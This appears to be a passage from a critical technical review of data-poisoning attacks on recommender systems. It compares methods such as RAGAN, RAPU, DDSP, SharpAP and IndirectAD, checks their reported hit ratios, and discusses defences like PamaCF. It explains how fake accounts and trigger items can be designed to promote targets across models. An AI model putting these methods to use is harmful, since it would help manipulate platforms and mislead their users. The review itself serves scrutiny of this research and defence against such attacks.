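| Leg-UP | 46.8 | 24.4 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 5.4 |
| RAGAN | 63.1 | 42.1 | 25.7 | 24.9 | 20.4 | 13.1 |

The hit ratios are high partly because the datasets are small. The musical-instruments data has 1,429 users and about 11 reviews per product, so 43 fake users can supply most of a target's reviews.

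LightGCN, the graph model, was the hardest victim to influence in every row. The researchers suggest this may be because of how it combines neighbours' vectors, but they did not test this. A mismatch between surrogate and victim can't be the only cause, because fake users with random fillers, which involve no surrogate, lost even more of their effect. On the instruments data, the hit ratio for these random-filler users was 77% lower on LightGCN than on WRMF, while RAGAN's was 59% lower. To separate a victim's own resistance from the effect of a poor match, researchers have to design fake users on a graph surrogate too, as Xie and colleagues did in 2026 when they compared WRMF and LightGCN surrogates.

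The other two attacks in the table provide only slight evidence that matching the surrogate to the victim matters. Huang and colleagues built their attack for NeuMF, which is closely related to NCF, and Leg-UP uses WRMF as its surrogate. As expected, Leg-UP did better than Huang and colleagues' attack on WRMF, but it also did better on NCF on two of the three datasets. On LightGCN, which neither attack uses as a surrogate, Huang and colleagues' attack did slightly better on all three.

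An ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, measures the surrogate's contribution more directly. Without the surrogate's feedback on how well the target ranked, RAGAN's hit ratio on the instruments data fell from 63.1% to 46.7% on WRMF and from 25.7% to 14.1% on LightGCN. Copying the tastes of suitable real users and giving the target five stars therefore produced more than half of the effect, even against LightGCN, the harder victim. The surrogate mattered more on Yelp, where removing its feedback halved the hit ratio on both models.

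When the researchers withheld the example reviews from the language model, the hit ratio on WRMF fell from 63.1% to 55.8%. This is harder to explain, because WRMF, NCF and LightGCN don't use review text. Better reviews can help against these victims only indirectly, by changing which items and ratings the generator selects. The effect of matching the surrogate to the victim is clearer when the victim uses reviews. On the instruments data, RAGAN reached 74.4% against its own surrogate model, DeepCoNN++, and 56.2% against the related DeepCoNN. On Yelp the figures were 45.0% and 26.0%.

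### Missing clicks and false clicks

All the results so far assume that the attacker has the whole interaction table. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker with only 30% of it, using MovieLens-1M, randomly chosen targets and 5% fake users (about 300 accounts). The victim still trained on the whole table.

With the full rating table, the attack put a target film into the top-ten lists of 0.99% of real users, or about 60 of 6,040. With 30% of each user's ratings it reached 0.92%, and with the complete ratings of 30% of users 0.91%, about 55 people in both cases. Without an attack, the figure was 0.17%, or about 10 people, so having 70% less data reduced the attack's gain by roughly a tenth.

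Two things make this less impressive. Fake users with random fillers, which need no data, reached 0.69%, so most of the increase did not depend on the table. Counting only the advantage over random fillers, the loss was about a quarter. MovieLens-1M is also unusually dense. Its users have rated 166 films each on average, and 30% of that is 50, more than the 33 venues in the average Gowalla user's complete record, so an attacker who holds 30% of a sparse table is much worse off.

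RAGAN's test used sparser data and removed a smaller share of it. With half of the data, the attack kept between 86% and 96% of its hit ratio across five victims and two datasets. On both datasets, the attack lost the most against LightGCN, which was also the hardest model to influence, though the differences are small.

Missing interactions weaken a surrogate but don't mislead it much. If two films have 100 viewers in common and the attacker can see 30 of them, the surrogate still learns that the films go together. False interactions are more harmful. The RAGAN paper points out that platforms may restrict access to their data or even add noise to it to protect users' privacy, and in a sparse table a little noise can outnumber the real interactions. The Amazon car-products data has 2,928 users, 1,835 products and 20,473 ratings. Turning 1% of the blank cells into clicks would add about 53,500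 false ones, more than two for every real one. A surrogate trained on that table would learn many connections between products that no real customer had made.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack for this situation, called RAPU, in *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data*. It has two versions. One adds a probabilistic model to the usual two-level search. The model estimates which users and items have enough data and have not been changed much, and the attack builds its fake profiles from those. The other works backwards through the recommender's learning process, from the recommendations the attacker wants to the clicks that would produce them, and uses simple rules suited to the type of data to limit the damage from gaps and noise.

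Choosing reliable records in this way makes some users harder to reach. An attacker can best model the users and items with plenty of data, but the fake profiles will then connect the target mainly to popular items and active users. Everyone else is harder to reach, and on a sparse platform they are the majority. Attacks that use random filler items need no reliable data, so noise does not weaken them, and they are the baseline to compare against in any experiment on perturbed data.

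### A tenth of the data, with the order of clicks

An attacker targeting a sequential recommender must also get the order of each fake user's clicks right. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, give their attacker a tenth of the real interactions, reasoning that only some of a shop's customers publish reviews. Their attack, DDSP, trains a SASRec surrogate on that tenth and never queries the victim. For Amazon's beauty products, the tenth is about 20,000 interactions spread over 12,101 products, or fewer than two per product.

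DDSP changes the attack loss. The usual losses reward the surrogate for ranking the target above the items in a user's list, and it can do so by pushing down things the user really likes. That makes recommendations worse, which a platform might notice. DDSP instead minimises

Σ over users u, Σ over items i in u's top-K list, (r(u,i) − r(u,t))²

where r(u,t) is the target's score. Zhao and colleagues call this dual promotion because it is meant to raise the target and the user's favourites together. Taken alone, the formula does not do that. If a favourite scores 3 and the target scores 1, a gradient step raises the target and lowers the favourite. But the pull weakens as the scores approach each other and stops when they are equal, while the ordinary training loss keeps raising the favourites. Because the two losses conflict less, Zhao and colleagues can train the surrogate on both at once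 instead of solving a two-level problem. An extra term moves the target's vector closer to those of the favourites and away from everything else.

The attack builds a fake history by picking a random first item, then extending it one item at a time from the surrogate's suggestions for what comes next. A surrogate that has learned to favour the target would suggest it repeatedly, which would look suspicious and tie the target to few other items. DDSP therefore scores each possible history on both how well its items fit and how much they differ from one another, and it keeps several candidate histories as it builds them.

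With 1% fake users and one unpopular target, HR@10 on the beauty data rose from 0.01% to 4.3% when the victim was also SASRec. The 224 fake accounts thus put the target in the top ten for about 960 of the 22,363 real users. HR@10 reached 3.2% on CL4SRec, which adds a second training task to a SASRec-style transformer. On sports products it reached 5.9% on SASRec and 4.1% on CL4SRec. The attack lost between a quarter and a third of its effect when the victim changed, but the two models are closely related, so this is only a somewhat harder test than changing the number of layers. In these results, Zhao and colleagues also do not compare the surrogate trained on 10% of the data with one trained on all of it, so the effect of the missing 90% is unknown.

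In the same comparison, CLeaR, which ignores the order of clicks, scored 3.5% against SASRec on the beauty data but 0.3% against CL4SRec. An attack designed for recommenders with extra training tasks like CL4SRec's scored slightly higher against CL4SRec, at 2.7% compared with 2.5% against SASRec, but it also halved the accuracy of CL4SRec's ordinary recommendations, from 7.6% to 3.7%. DDSP left that accuracy at 7.3%.

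The hidden data in this experiment also resembles the visible data more than it would in practice. The Amazon datasets consist of reviews, so the 90% that the attacker can't see also comes from reviewers. A real shop's data would include customers who never write reviews, and a surrogate built from reviewers' data could be wrong about what those customers buy.

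## SharpAP (2026): measuring and reducing the loss of effect on a different model

Xie and colleagues argue that the usual way of designing fake users is fragile because the search *overfits* the surrogate, producing fake profiles that exploit peculiarities of that one model. As an example, they used RevAdv, the attack of Tang and colleagues, to design 60 fake users on WRMF that promote five randomly chosen MovieLens-1M films, then trained several victims on the poisoned data. HR@10 rose by 32% when the victim was also WRMF, but by 16% on BPR, 22% on LightGCN and 18% on SGL. SGL is LightGCN with an extra training task that pushes the vectors for a user or item to be similar across two altered views of the interaction graph.

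The lifts on the other models are between half and two thirds of the lift on WRMF. This is consistent with overfitting, but BPR and the graph models may simply be harder to influence. The runs with a LightGCN surrogate, described below, help distinguish these explanations.

### Designing fake users for the worst nearby model

Their remedy, SharpAP, starts from an ideal that nobody can compute. Take every model that fits the poisoned data well, and find the one on which the attack does worst. The attack loss averaged over all these models cannot exceed the loss on the worst of them, so fake users that succeed there should succeed on average too. Since there are far too many models to search, SharpAP looks only at small changes to the trained surrogate:

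choose F to minimise the maximum, over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, of L_attack(θ*(F) + Δ)

F and θ*(F) are the fake data and the trained surrogate's parameters, as in RevAdv. Δ is a change to those parameters, ‖Δ‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and ε is the radius of the search, 0.05 in the main experiments. With ε = 0 this is RevAdv's problem. SharpAP keeps RevAdv's search and adds two steps to each round, just after training the surrogate:

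1. Compute g, the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the surrogate's parameters. It points in the direction in which the attack gets worse fastest.
2. Move the parameters a distance ε in that direction, so that Δ = ε · g / ‖g‖.

SharpAP then computes the gradient for the fake table at the shifted parameters instead of the trained ones and finishes the round as RevAdv does.

Suppose one set of fake users gives an attack loss of 1.0 on the trained surrogate, with a gradient of length 10, and another gives 1.1 with a gradient of length 2. RevAdv selects the first set because its loss is lower. Shifting the surrogate's parameters by 0.05 in the worst direction raises the losses to about 1.5 and 1.2, so SharpAP selects the second set. That set is slightly less successful on the surrogate, but its success is less sensitive to the surrogate's exact parameters.

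In WRMF, the shift raises the attack loss by moving a target film's vector away from the vectors of real users and moving competing films' vectors towards them. In each round, SharpAP therefore puts the targets at a small disadvantage and looks for fake users who can overcome it.

The handicap adds little computation, since each round needs only one more backward pass. On MovieLens-1M, RevAdv took 465 seconds without SharpAP and 483 seconds with it. Any attack that follows a gradient through a surrogate can use SharpAP, and Xie and colleagues add it to five: RevAdv, RAPU, DADA, CLeaR and DDSP.

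The idea comes from ordinary model training. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, because such models tend to do better on new data. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, applied this to poisoning image classifiers. They designed their poisoned images on a surrogate network, ResNet18, and then trained other networks on them. In attacks meant to get one chosen picture misclassified, their method raised the success rate from 73.1% to 80.1% on ResNet18 and from 36.2% to 41.5% on a vision transformer, which has a very different design. The gain was about the same on both networks, and most of the drop in success from changing architecture remained.

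### What the bound covers

Xie and colleagues also offer a proof that the local search helps against other models. Let θv be the victim's parameters. They assume that θv lies within a distance ε of θ*, and that the gradient of the attack loss changes no faster than some constant c times the distance moved. Then:

L_attack(θv) ≤ L_attack(θ*) + ε · ‖g‖ + (c/2) · ε²

The proof expands the loss around θ*. Moving from θ* to θv increases the loss by at most the inner product of g with θv − θ*, plus a curvature term of at most (c/2)ε². The inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is at most ε‖g‖. SharpAP minimises approximately the loss at θ* plus ε‖g‖, so it lowers the upper bound on the victim's attack loss.

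The algebra is fine, but the argument depends on a victim's parameters lying that close. Xie and colleagues reason that because recommenders of this kind all learn user and item vectors from the same clicks, their solutions should fall in a fairly small region of a shared space. They do not report the distance between any two trained models.

Distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much two factor models differ. Rotating all the vectors of a WRMF model together changes the parameters but leaves every inner product the same, so the scores don't change. The vectors also keep their lengths, so the λ term in the training loss doesn't change either. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) note in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that any rotation of a solution to a regularized matrix factorization is an equally good solution.

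Reversing the sign of every number in a trained WRMF model does not change which films it recommends to anyone. On MovieLens-1M with 60 fake users, the model has 9,306 vectors. If each has length 1, the original and reversed models are about 193 apart, while the search radius is 0.05.

Since the attack loss depends only on the scores, one could fix this problem by rotating the victim's vectors as close as possible to the surrogate's before measuring the distance. But the radius is so small that the assumption would probably still fail. If every vector has length 1 and the victim's differ from the surrogate's by only 1% of that, the total distance is about 0.96, or 19 times the radius.

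Training the same model twice can produce larger differences. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained three kinds of matrix factorization ten times each on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They compared each item's ten nearest neighbours between runs, which rotation does not affect. On MovieLens-1M, runs shared roughly eight of the ten neighbours for a BPR model and about seven for a probabilistic factorization. They shared fewer on sparser data. None of the three models is WRMF, so these figures are only a rough guide to it. Unpopular items had the least stable vectors, which matters because attackers often want to promote unpopular items.

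A more serious problem is that the inequality uses the same function L_attack on both sides, and that function turns parameters into scores by the surrogate's rule. LightGCN mixes in neighbours' vectors before scoring, so a LightGCN model and a WRMF model with identical starting vectors would produce different lists. The bound leaves out this difference. He and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit, since its search stays within one architecture and does not explicitly account for others.

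Xie and colleagues also plot the attack loss around the trained surrogate and find a smoother surface with SharpAP than without it. They vary the parameters in two random directions for this plot, but there is no reason to expect a change of architecture to resemble a random change in parameters.

The bound covers only a victim that is almost a copy of the surrogate, where nobody doubted that the attack would carry over. If SharpAP helps against LightGCN, the bound probably isn't the reason. Perhaps the handicap makes the fake users lift their targets by a wider margin, and part of that margin remains when another model computes the scores. One could test this guess by simply subtracting a constant from the targets' scores during the search.

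### Five victims on three datasets

The experiments test transfer much more directly than the bound does. Xie and colleagues use the datasets MovieLens-1M (6,014 users and 3,232 films, counting only five-star ratings as clicks), Gowalla, and Amazon-book (52,643 users and 91,599 books). The victim models are WRMF, BPR, LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL, a graph model that adds a little noise to its vectors during training. The attack adds one fake user for every 100 real ones, and each result is an average over ten runs.

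On MovieLens-1M, LightGCN trained on clean data put at least one of the five targets in the top 20 for about 251 users. Adding RevAdv's 60 fake users to the training data raised this to about 295, and combining RevAdv with SharpAP raised it to 386. SharpAP tripled the number of extra users reached, from 44 to 135. The table gives the percentage by which each attack raised HR@20 above the clean baseline, always with a WRMF surrogate.

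| Data | Attack | WRMF | BPR | LightGCN | SGL | SimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | RevAdv | 21 | 13 | 18 | 15 | 34 |
| MovieLens-1M | RevAdv with SharpAP | 28 | 48 | 54 | 34 | 54 |
| Gowalla | RevAdv | 13 | 10 | 67 | 66 | 31 |
| Gowalla | RevAdv with SharpAP | 19 | 30 | 115 | 99 | 47 |
| Amazon-book | RevAdv | 13 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 32 |
| Amazon-book | RevAdv with SharpAP | 20 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 45 |

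On Gowalla, RevAdv produced a 67% lift on LightGCN but only 13% on WRMF, its own surrogate, the opposite of what we would expect if fake users overfit their surrogate. The attack reached 87 more users on LightGCN and 21 more on WRMF, so the difference is not just a result of small baselines inflating the percentages. Across the three datasets, the lift on a different model exceeded the lift on WRMF in five of twelve comparisons.

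LightGCN trained on Gowalla seems to be easy to influence by any method. Fake users with random fillers raised its hit ratio by 16% but had no effect on WRMF. In the RAGAN experiments on the musical-instruments and Yelp data, by contrast, LightGCN was the hardest victim to influence. A victim's susceptibility evidently depends on the dataset as much as on the type of model, and it can easily outweigh what the attack loses when the surrogate differs from the victim.

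Xie and colleagues write that SharpAP, built on RevAdv, boosts HR@20 by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF. Those gains are over the clean baseline, so they include what RevAdv achieves alone. Compared with RevAdv, SharpAP added 30% on BPR, 31% on LightGCN and 5% on WRMF. The results still favour the method, since it strengthened the attack on other models far more than on the surrogate, unlike the image-classifier version.

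Adding SharpAP raised HR@20 in all 75 comparisons across five attacks, five victims and three datasets, though sometimes by very little. For RAPU against WRMF on Gowalla, HR@20 rose from 1.36% to 1.39%.

How much this matters to an attacker depends on the size of the platform. Amazon-book has nearly 53,000 users, so 1% is 526 fake accounts, each with up to 57 books. Compared with no attack on LightGCN, RevAdv got the five target books into the recommendation lists of about 7 more people, and SharpAP about 16 more, or one for every 33 fake accounts.

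The percentage gains on MovieLens-1M are also measured against unreliable baselines. Every model recommends 20 of 3,232 films to each user, so five films picked at random should appear in at most 3.1% of lists on average, whatever the model. The clean scores were 6.1% on WRMF and 1.7% on SGL. The choice of films must therefore have mattered a good deal, and a different draw could change the percentage gains. The clean LightGCN score also varied by about 0.7 percentage points between runs, as much as RevAdv's average gain on that model.

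Xie and colleagues report SimGCL's clean HR@20 on MovieLens-1M as 1.52% in the results with a WRMF surrogate but 2.42% in the results with a LightGCN surrogate. The two should match, because an unattacked model does not depend on the attacker's surrogate, and the other four clean scores are identical in both places. If 2.42% were the right baseline for the WRMF results, RevAdv's 2.03% and SharpAP's 2.34% would both be decreases. The 34% and 54% gains in the MovieLens rows above are therefore best disregarded.

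### Designing the fake users on LightGCN instead

The LightGCN surrogate allows an estimate of how much effect an attack loses when the surrogate and victim models differ, using the same victims and data. The table gives HR@20 in percent on MovieLens-1M, without SimGCL.

| Surrogate | Attack | WRMF | BPR | LightGCN | SGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | clean baseline | 6.14 | 2.94 | 4.17 | 1.71 |
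| WRMF | RevAdv | 7.43 | 3.33 | 4.91 | 1.96 |
| LightGCN | RevAdv | 7.03 | 3.11 | 5.32 | 1.82 |
| WRMF | RevAdv with SharpAP | 7.83 | 4.34 | 6.42 | 2.29 |
| LightGCN | RevAdv with SharpAP | 7.83 | 4.34 | 6.08 | 2.14 |

RevAdv did best on both WRMF and LightGCN when the surrogate was the same model as the victim. Fake users designed on WRMF gained 0.74 points on LightGCN, against 1.15 for those designed on LightGCN itself. Fake users designed on LightGCN gained 0.89 points on WRMF, against 1.29 for those designed on WRMF. Using a different model as the surrogate reduced the gain by about a third in both cases. This is better evidence for overfitting than the motivating example because it holds the victim fixed and changes only the surrogate, though it comes from a single dataset.

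On SGL, the fake users designed on WRMF did slightly better than those designed on LightGCN, though the difference is small enough to be noise. LightGCN and SGL are both graph models, but using a surrogate from the same family seems to have brought no advantage. Xie and colleagues suggest that poisoned data designed on LightGCN overfits features of its graph aggregation. But SGL builds on LightGCN, so fake users adapted to those features should have done relatively well there.

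SharpAP with a WRMF surrogate reached 6.42% on LightGCN (386 users), more than the 5.32% (320 users) that RevAdv reached with LightGCN itself as the surrogate. If SharpAP only recovered the effect lost to the mismatch between surrogate and target, it could not beat this matched attack. It did so by a wide margin, so it must also improve the search itself, for instance by steering it away from poor solutions. Some of the improvement that Xie and colleagues attribute to transfer probably comes from this better search.

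In the table, SharpAP's hit ratios on WRMF and BPR are the same to the last digit for both surrogates, and so are its NDCG scores. The fake users came from different models and each figure is an average of ten random runs, so a coincidence is very unlikely and a copying error looks more plausible. The conclusions hold without these figures, because the four other attacks give similar results and their numbers differ between the two surrogates.

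Xie and colleagues' baselines omit an obvious alternative for an attacker unsure of the victim model, which is to design fake users against several surrogates at once, say WRMF, BPR and LightGCN. It is therefore unclear whether perturbing one recommender works better than training three. In image experiments, He and colleagues found that such an ensemble could reach success rates similar to their own method's if it included enough models, but took far longer. Mao and colleagues try to improve transfer differently, by promoting the target through a second item.

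Xie and colleagues tried radius values from 0.005 to 0.2 and measured the results on a LightGCN victim, which a real attacker could not do. A middle value worked best. A very small radius reproduced the underlying attack, and a large one pushed the surrogate too far from any model a platform would train. The value of 0.05 may be a default inherited from He and colleagues, who used it for image classifiers, but an attacker could not tell in advance whether it suited a particular platform.

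### Obscure targets and single groups

Random targets include some popular films, which are easier to promote. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the MovieLens-1M test with five targets from the most popular 20% of films, and again with five from the remaining 80%. For popular targets on LightGCN, the number of users with at least one target in their top 20 rose from 489 to 618 with RevAdv and to 797 with SharpAP. For unpopular targets, it rose from 28 to 47 with RevAdv and to 53 with SharpAP.

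The relative lift was larger for the unpopular films, at 91% with SharpAP against 63% for the popular ones, but SharpAP itself added only six people. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of interaction data for unpopular items, which makes their vectors less stable and leaves them farther from real users. This agrees with what Gabbolini and colleagues found about retraining, and it would also explain why searching a small neighbourhood of one trained model helps less with these items. SharpAP is therefore least useful to attackers selling obscure products, who have the most reason to pay for fake accounts.

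Some attackers want to reach one kind of user rather than everybody, so a further test measures how well the attack promotes the targets to the 1,705 women in MovieLens-1M while affecting the 4,309 men as little as possible. The score, D@10, is HR@10 among women minus HR@10 among men. For unpopular targets on WRMF, RevAdv reached 0.14 percentage points and SharpAP 1.05, which Xie and colleagues describe as a 600% improvement. A gap of 1.05 points corresponds to about 18 women. For popular targets, the gap was already 2.69 points without any attack, and it grew to 4.12 with RevAdv and 5.37 with SharpAP.

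### Three defences

Xie and colleagues then train the victim models with one of three published defences. PCA, named after principal component analysis, tries to detect fake users and removes them from the data before training. APT adds fake users of its own to the training data to make the model more robust.

The third defence, PamaCF, uses the same mathematics as the attack. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, designed it as a form of adversarial training, in which the platform minimises:

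L_train(θ) + λ · L_train(θ + Δ)

Here Δ is the small change to the user and item vectors that makes the recommender's ordinary training loss as large as possible, and λ sets how much this worst case counts. SharpAP also shifts the vectors, but to where the attack is weakest. Earlier versions of this defence used the same size of shift for all users. Zhang, Cao and colleagues show, for a simplified recommender with a single item, that larger shifts reduce errors more, up to a limit that differs between users. In practical models this limit grows with the length of the user's vector, so PamaCF uses larger shifts for users with longer vectors.

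Their claimed advantage over detection is that the platform doesn't need to know what an attack looks like. Detectors usually rely on assumptions about attack patterns or on labelled examples of fake users. When those are wrong, detectors can miss the attack and penalize real customers.

The table gives HR@10 in percent on MovieLens-1M, with a WRMF surrogate.

| Victim | Attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
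|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | RevAdv | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| BPR | RevAdv with SharpAP | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| LightGCN | RevAdv | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| LightGCN | RevAdv with SharpAP | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.53 | 2.16 |

All three defences lowered the hit ratio, and PamaCF worked best against SharpAP. Even against PamaCF, SharpAP reached more users than RevAdv did with no defence, about 130 on LightGCN compared with 112. SharpAP built on RAPU also did better against PamaCF than RAPU did with no defence. When SharpAP was built on DADA, however, PamaCF lowered its hit ratio on LightGCN to 2.04%, slightly below the 2.11% for DADA with no defence.

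The results don't include clean scores, meaning scores without an attack, so the defences may look weaker than they are. Some users would see the target films anyway, and no defence should be expected to prevent that. The clean scores can be estimated from the motivating example, where RevAdv raised HR@10 by 16% on BPR and 22% on LightGCN. If RevAdv's scores of 1.25% and 1.86% in the table come from the same experiment, the clean scores were about 1.08% and 1.52%. On that estimate, PamaCF removed nearly half of SharpAP's gain on BPR and 40% of it on LightGCN.

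The group attack supports this, because Xie and colleagues do report its clean scores. For popular targets, PamaCF removed 51% of SharpAP's gain in D@10 on BPR and 38% on LightGCN. Both calculations use the clean score of an undefended model. A model trained with PamaCF might recommend the targets more or less often even on clean data, but Xie and colleagues did not measure this.

The PamaCF paper reported a larger advantage for its defence, an average reduction of 44.92% in attack success compared with the best rival defence. Against SharpAP, hit ratios under PamaCF were only 2% to 10% lower than under the better of PCA and APT. Part of the gap arises because these hit ratios include clean exposure, and the two papers also use different attacks and defences.

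The evidence that SharpAP's fake users are harder to detect is weak. Xie and colleagues plot the vectors that a poisoned LightGCN learns for 1,000 real users and all 60 fake ones, compressed to two dimensions. RevAdv's fake users form tight clusters, while SharpAP's are scattered among the real users. But such compression distorts distances, and in the detection tests PCA lowered SharpAP's hit ratio more than RevAdv's, by 10% versus 3% on BPR and 7% versus 1% on LightGCN. When SharpAP was built on RAPU or DADA, it lost no more to PCA than the original attack did, and sometimes less.

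## IndirectAD (2025): promoting an item through a second item

SharpAP makes each fake account more effective, but Xie and colleagues still use one for every hundred real users in their main experiments. With IndirectAD, Mao and colleagues try to reduce this to one per thousand real users, or even one per two thousand. At one per two thousand, an attacker would need 500 fake accounts on a platform with a million users.

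Mao and colleagues overstate the novelty a little. They write in their abstract that poisoning attacks typically need at least 1% of the user base, but Fang and colleagues had already reported a large effect on Yelp with 0.5%. The claim fits other attacks better. When Huang and colleagues cut the share of fake users on MovieLens-100K from 5% to 0.5%, the hit ratio for random targets fell from 1.51% to 0.34%, barely above the 0.25% measured without an attack.

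IndirectAD relies on some items being much easier to promote than others. If the people the attacker wants to reach have no interest in the target item, the attacker looks for a second item, the *trigger item*, that they would readily accept. Every fake user clicks on both. The recommender learns that the two go together, so promoting the trigger also promotes the target. Mao and colleagues took the idea from Trojan attacks on image classifiers, in which a hidden pattern in a picture makes the classifier give the label the attacker wants.

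### A shop with nine runners

Mao and colleagues illustrate the attack with a political hat as the target and a headband as the trigger. Suppose a shop links two products once at least two customers have bought both, and recommends to each customer whatever is linked to something they own. Nine of its customers are runners. Each owns one of three brands of shoes, with three runners per brand. Two of the three runners with each brand also own a headband, and none owns the hat.

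Each fake account can buy two items. In a direct attack, two accounts buy the hat and the first brand of shoes, which puts the hat in three runners' lists. Reaching all nine runners this way takes six accounts. If the first two accounts buy the hat and the headband instead, six runners see the hat.

The shop already recommends the headband to the other three runners because it is linked to their shoes. Any of them who buys it will see the hat next. A model with user and item vectors can recommend the hat even before they buy the headband, because the fake users pull the hat's vector towards the headband's.

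A direct attack such as RevAdv could also have picked the headband, because it can choose any filler items, including a trigger that every fake user shares. A perfect search would therefore do at least as well as IndirectAD on RevAdv's own attack loss. Real searches are imperfect, and the trigger probably helps by giving the search a good starting point and keeping it there.

### Choosing the trigger

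The attacker has half of the interaction data and trains a WRMF surrogate on it. The attack then has four steps:

1. For each candidate item, run one round of the usual search as if that item were the target, using a single batch of data, and record how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
2. Create fake users with random clicks, and add the target and the trigger to every profile.
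3. Improve the profiles with a gradient search like RevAdv's, but minimise α · L(target) + (1 − α) · L(trigger), where each L is the attack loss for one item. Mao and colleagues set α to 0.5.
4. After each round, put the target and the trigger back into every profile.

The first step uses a loss-based rule to measure how much an item could gain, which may differ from how popular it already is. Mao and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule, which picks the item that the target users rank highest relative to everyone else. On Amazon book data with 0.1% fake users, the simpler rule reached an HR@20 of 0.53% on WRMF, 0.50% on ItemAE and 0.26% on Mult-VAE, while the loss-based rule reached 1.14%, 0.76% and 0.76%. RevAdv, which uses no trigger item, reached 0%, 0% and 0.10%, so even the simpler rule's trigger was better than none.

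### How many people the attack reached

The victim models are WRMF, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, each trained on the full data. The datasets are Amazon reviews of books and of arts and crafts products, user activity on the games platform Steam, and MovieLens-1M. Each attack promotes one item, which by default lies between the 75th and 95th percentiles of popularity. Mao and colleagues measure HR@20 only among target users, who are either a random third of all users or one of ten clusters of users with similar histories.

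Every hit ratio in the main Books results is a multiple of 1/1,050, so the group probably had 1,050 users. The same reasoning gives 847 users for Steam, 952 for MovieLens-1M and about 63,000 for Arts. The table shows HR@20 in percent, with the implied number of users in brackets.

| Data | Fake users | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | 0.05% | 0.381 (4) | 0.095 (1) | 0.476 (5) |
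| Books | 0.1% | 1.143 (12) | 0.762 (8) | 0.762 (8) |
| Arts | none | 0.013 (8) | 0.017 (11) | 0.076 (48) |
| Arts | 0.05% | 0.029 (18) | 0.021 (13) | 0.168 (106) |
| Arts | 0.1% | 0.734 (463) | 0.111 (70) | 0.780 (492) |
| Steam | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam | 0.05% | 0.826 (7) | 0.236 (2) | 0.118 (1) |

With 0.1% fake users on Steam, IndirectAD reached seven or eight people on each victim. RevAdv never reached more than one person on Books or Steam with either budget. IndirectAD was clearly better, but the "more than eightfold" advantage that Mao and colleagues report on Books comes from reaching eight people instead of one. The whole numbers also suggest that each figure comes from a single run, and another run could easily give two or seven people instead of four.

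For MovieLens-1M, Mao and colleagues list clean scores twice, once for each budget. The two sets should match, but they differ by up to six people per victim, which gives an idea of this variation. With a 0.05% budget, which is at most three accounts, the attack also gained no more than six people on any victim, so its effect on that dataset is hard to tell from noise.

Another odd result is on Arts, where doubling the budget raised the number of extra people reached on WRMF from 10 to about 456. The target may need a certain number of fake clicks before it can enter many lists, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

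### The units of the Arts figures

Mao and colleagues cite the Arts results at 0.05% as evidence of "superior transferability", because HR@20 was higher on Mult-VAE (0.1680%) than on WRMF, the surrogate's own type (0.0285%). The table's values are percentages, since a hit rate written as a fraction could not reach the 1.1429 listed for Books.

These figures are also hit ratios after the attack, although Mao and colleagues describe the first as a "0.0285% promotion". Without the attack, the hit ratios were 0.0127% and 0.0761%, so the gains were 0.016 and 0.092 percentage points, or 10 and 58 people out of about 63,000. The attack multiplied the hit ratio by about 2.2 on both models. The absolute gain was larger on Mult-VAE because it was already recommending the item to six times as many people.

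### Popular and obscure targets

To see how an item's popularity matters, Mao and colleagues promoted different items from the Books data to a random third of users, about 25,600 people judging by the published figures. The table gives the lowest and highest HR@20 across the three victim models, in percent.

| Popularity of the target | Clean | 0.05% fake users | 0.1% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
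| Top 5% | 0.27–0.67 | 0.35–0.71 | 0.43–0.97 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0–0.03 | 0.01–0.33 | 0.28–0.50 |
| Below the 75th percentile | 0–0.03 | 0.004–0.06 | 0.07–0.15 |

With 0.1% fake users, items in the middle row gained between 73 and 120 people, depending on the victim, and bestsellers gained between 43 and 101. Obscure items gained far fewer. Mao and colleagues write that even 0.05% fake users can promote items of any popularity, but some of the successes for items below the 75th percentile amount to a gain of one person.

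With 0.1% fake users on WRMF, the attack reached 0.40% of a random third of users and 1.14% of a cluster with similar tastes. Mao and colleagues suggest that the random group's share was lower because no single trigger appeals to such a mixed group. But the random group is about 24 times larger, so the attack reached 103 people in it and 12 in the cluster. An attacker who wants as many viewers as possible would do better to target the random group.

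### Does a planted link work on every model?

Mao and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because models with different architectures all learn from which items share users, so any of them can learn a planted link between the trigger and the target. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, hold that transfer inevitably suffers when the surrogate and the victim differ in structure.

The Mult-VAE results mostly fit the first account. Mult-VAE is built very differently from WRMF, but on Arts the attack worked about equally well on both. On Books with the smaller budget, it reached five people on Mult-VAE and four on WRMF.

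The second account fits ItemAE better. On Arts with 0.1% fake users, the attack gained about 61 people on ItemAE and about 456 on WRMF. On Steam with 0.05% fake users, it also gained more on WRMF, the surrogate's own type (seven people), than on ItemAE (two) or Mult-VAE (one), though that gap almost closed at 0.1%. But Mao and colleagues designed all their fake users on WRMF, so ItemAE may simply be hard to influence.

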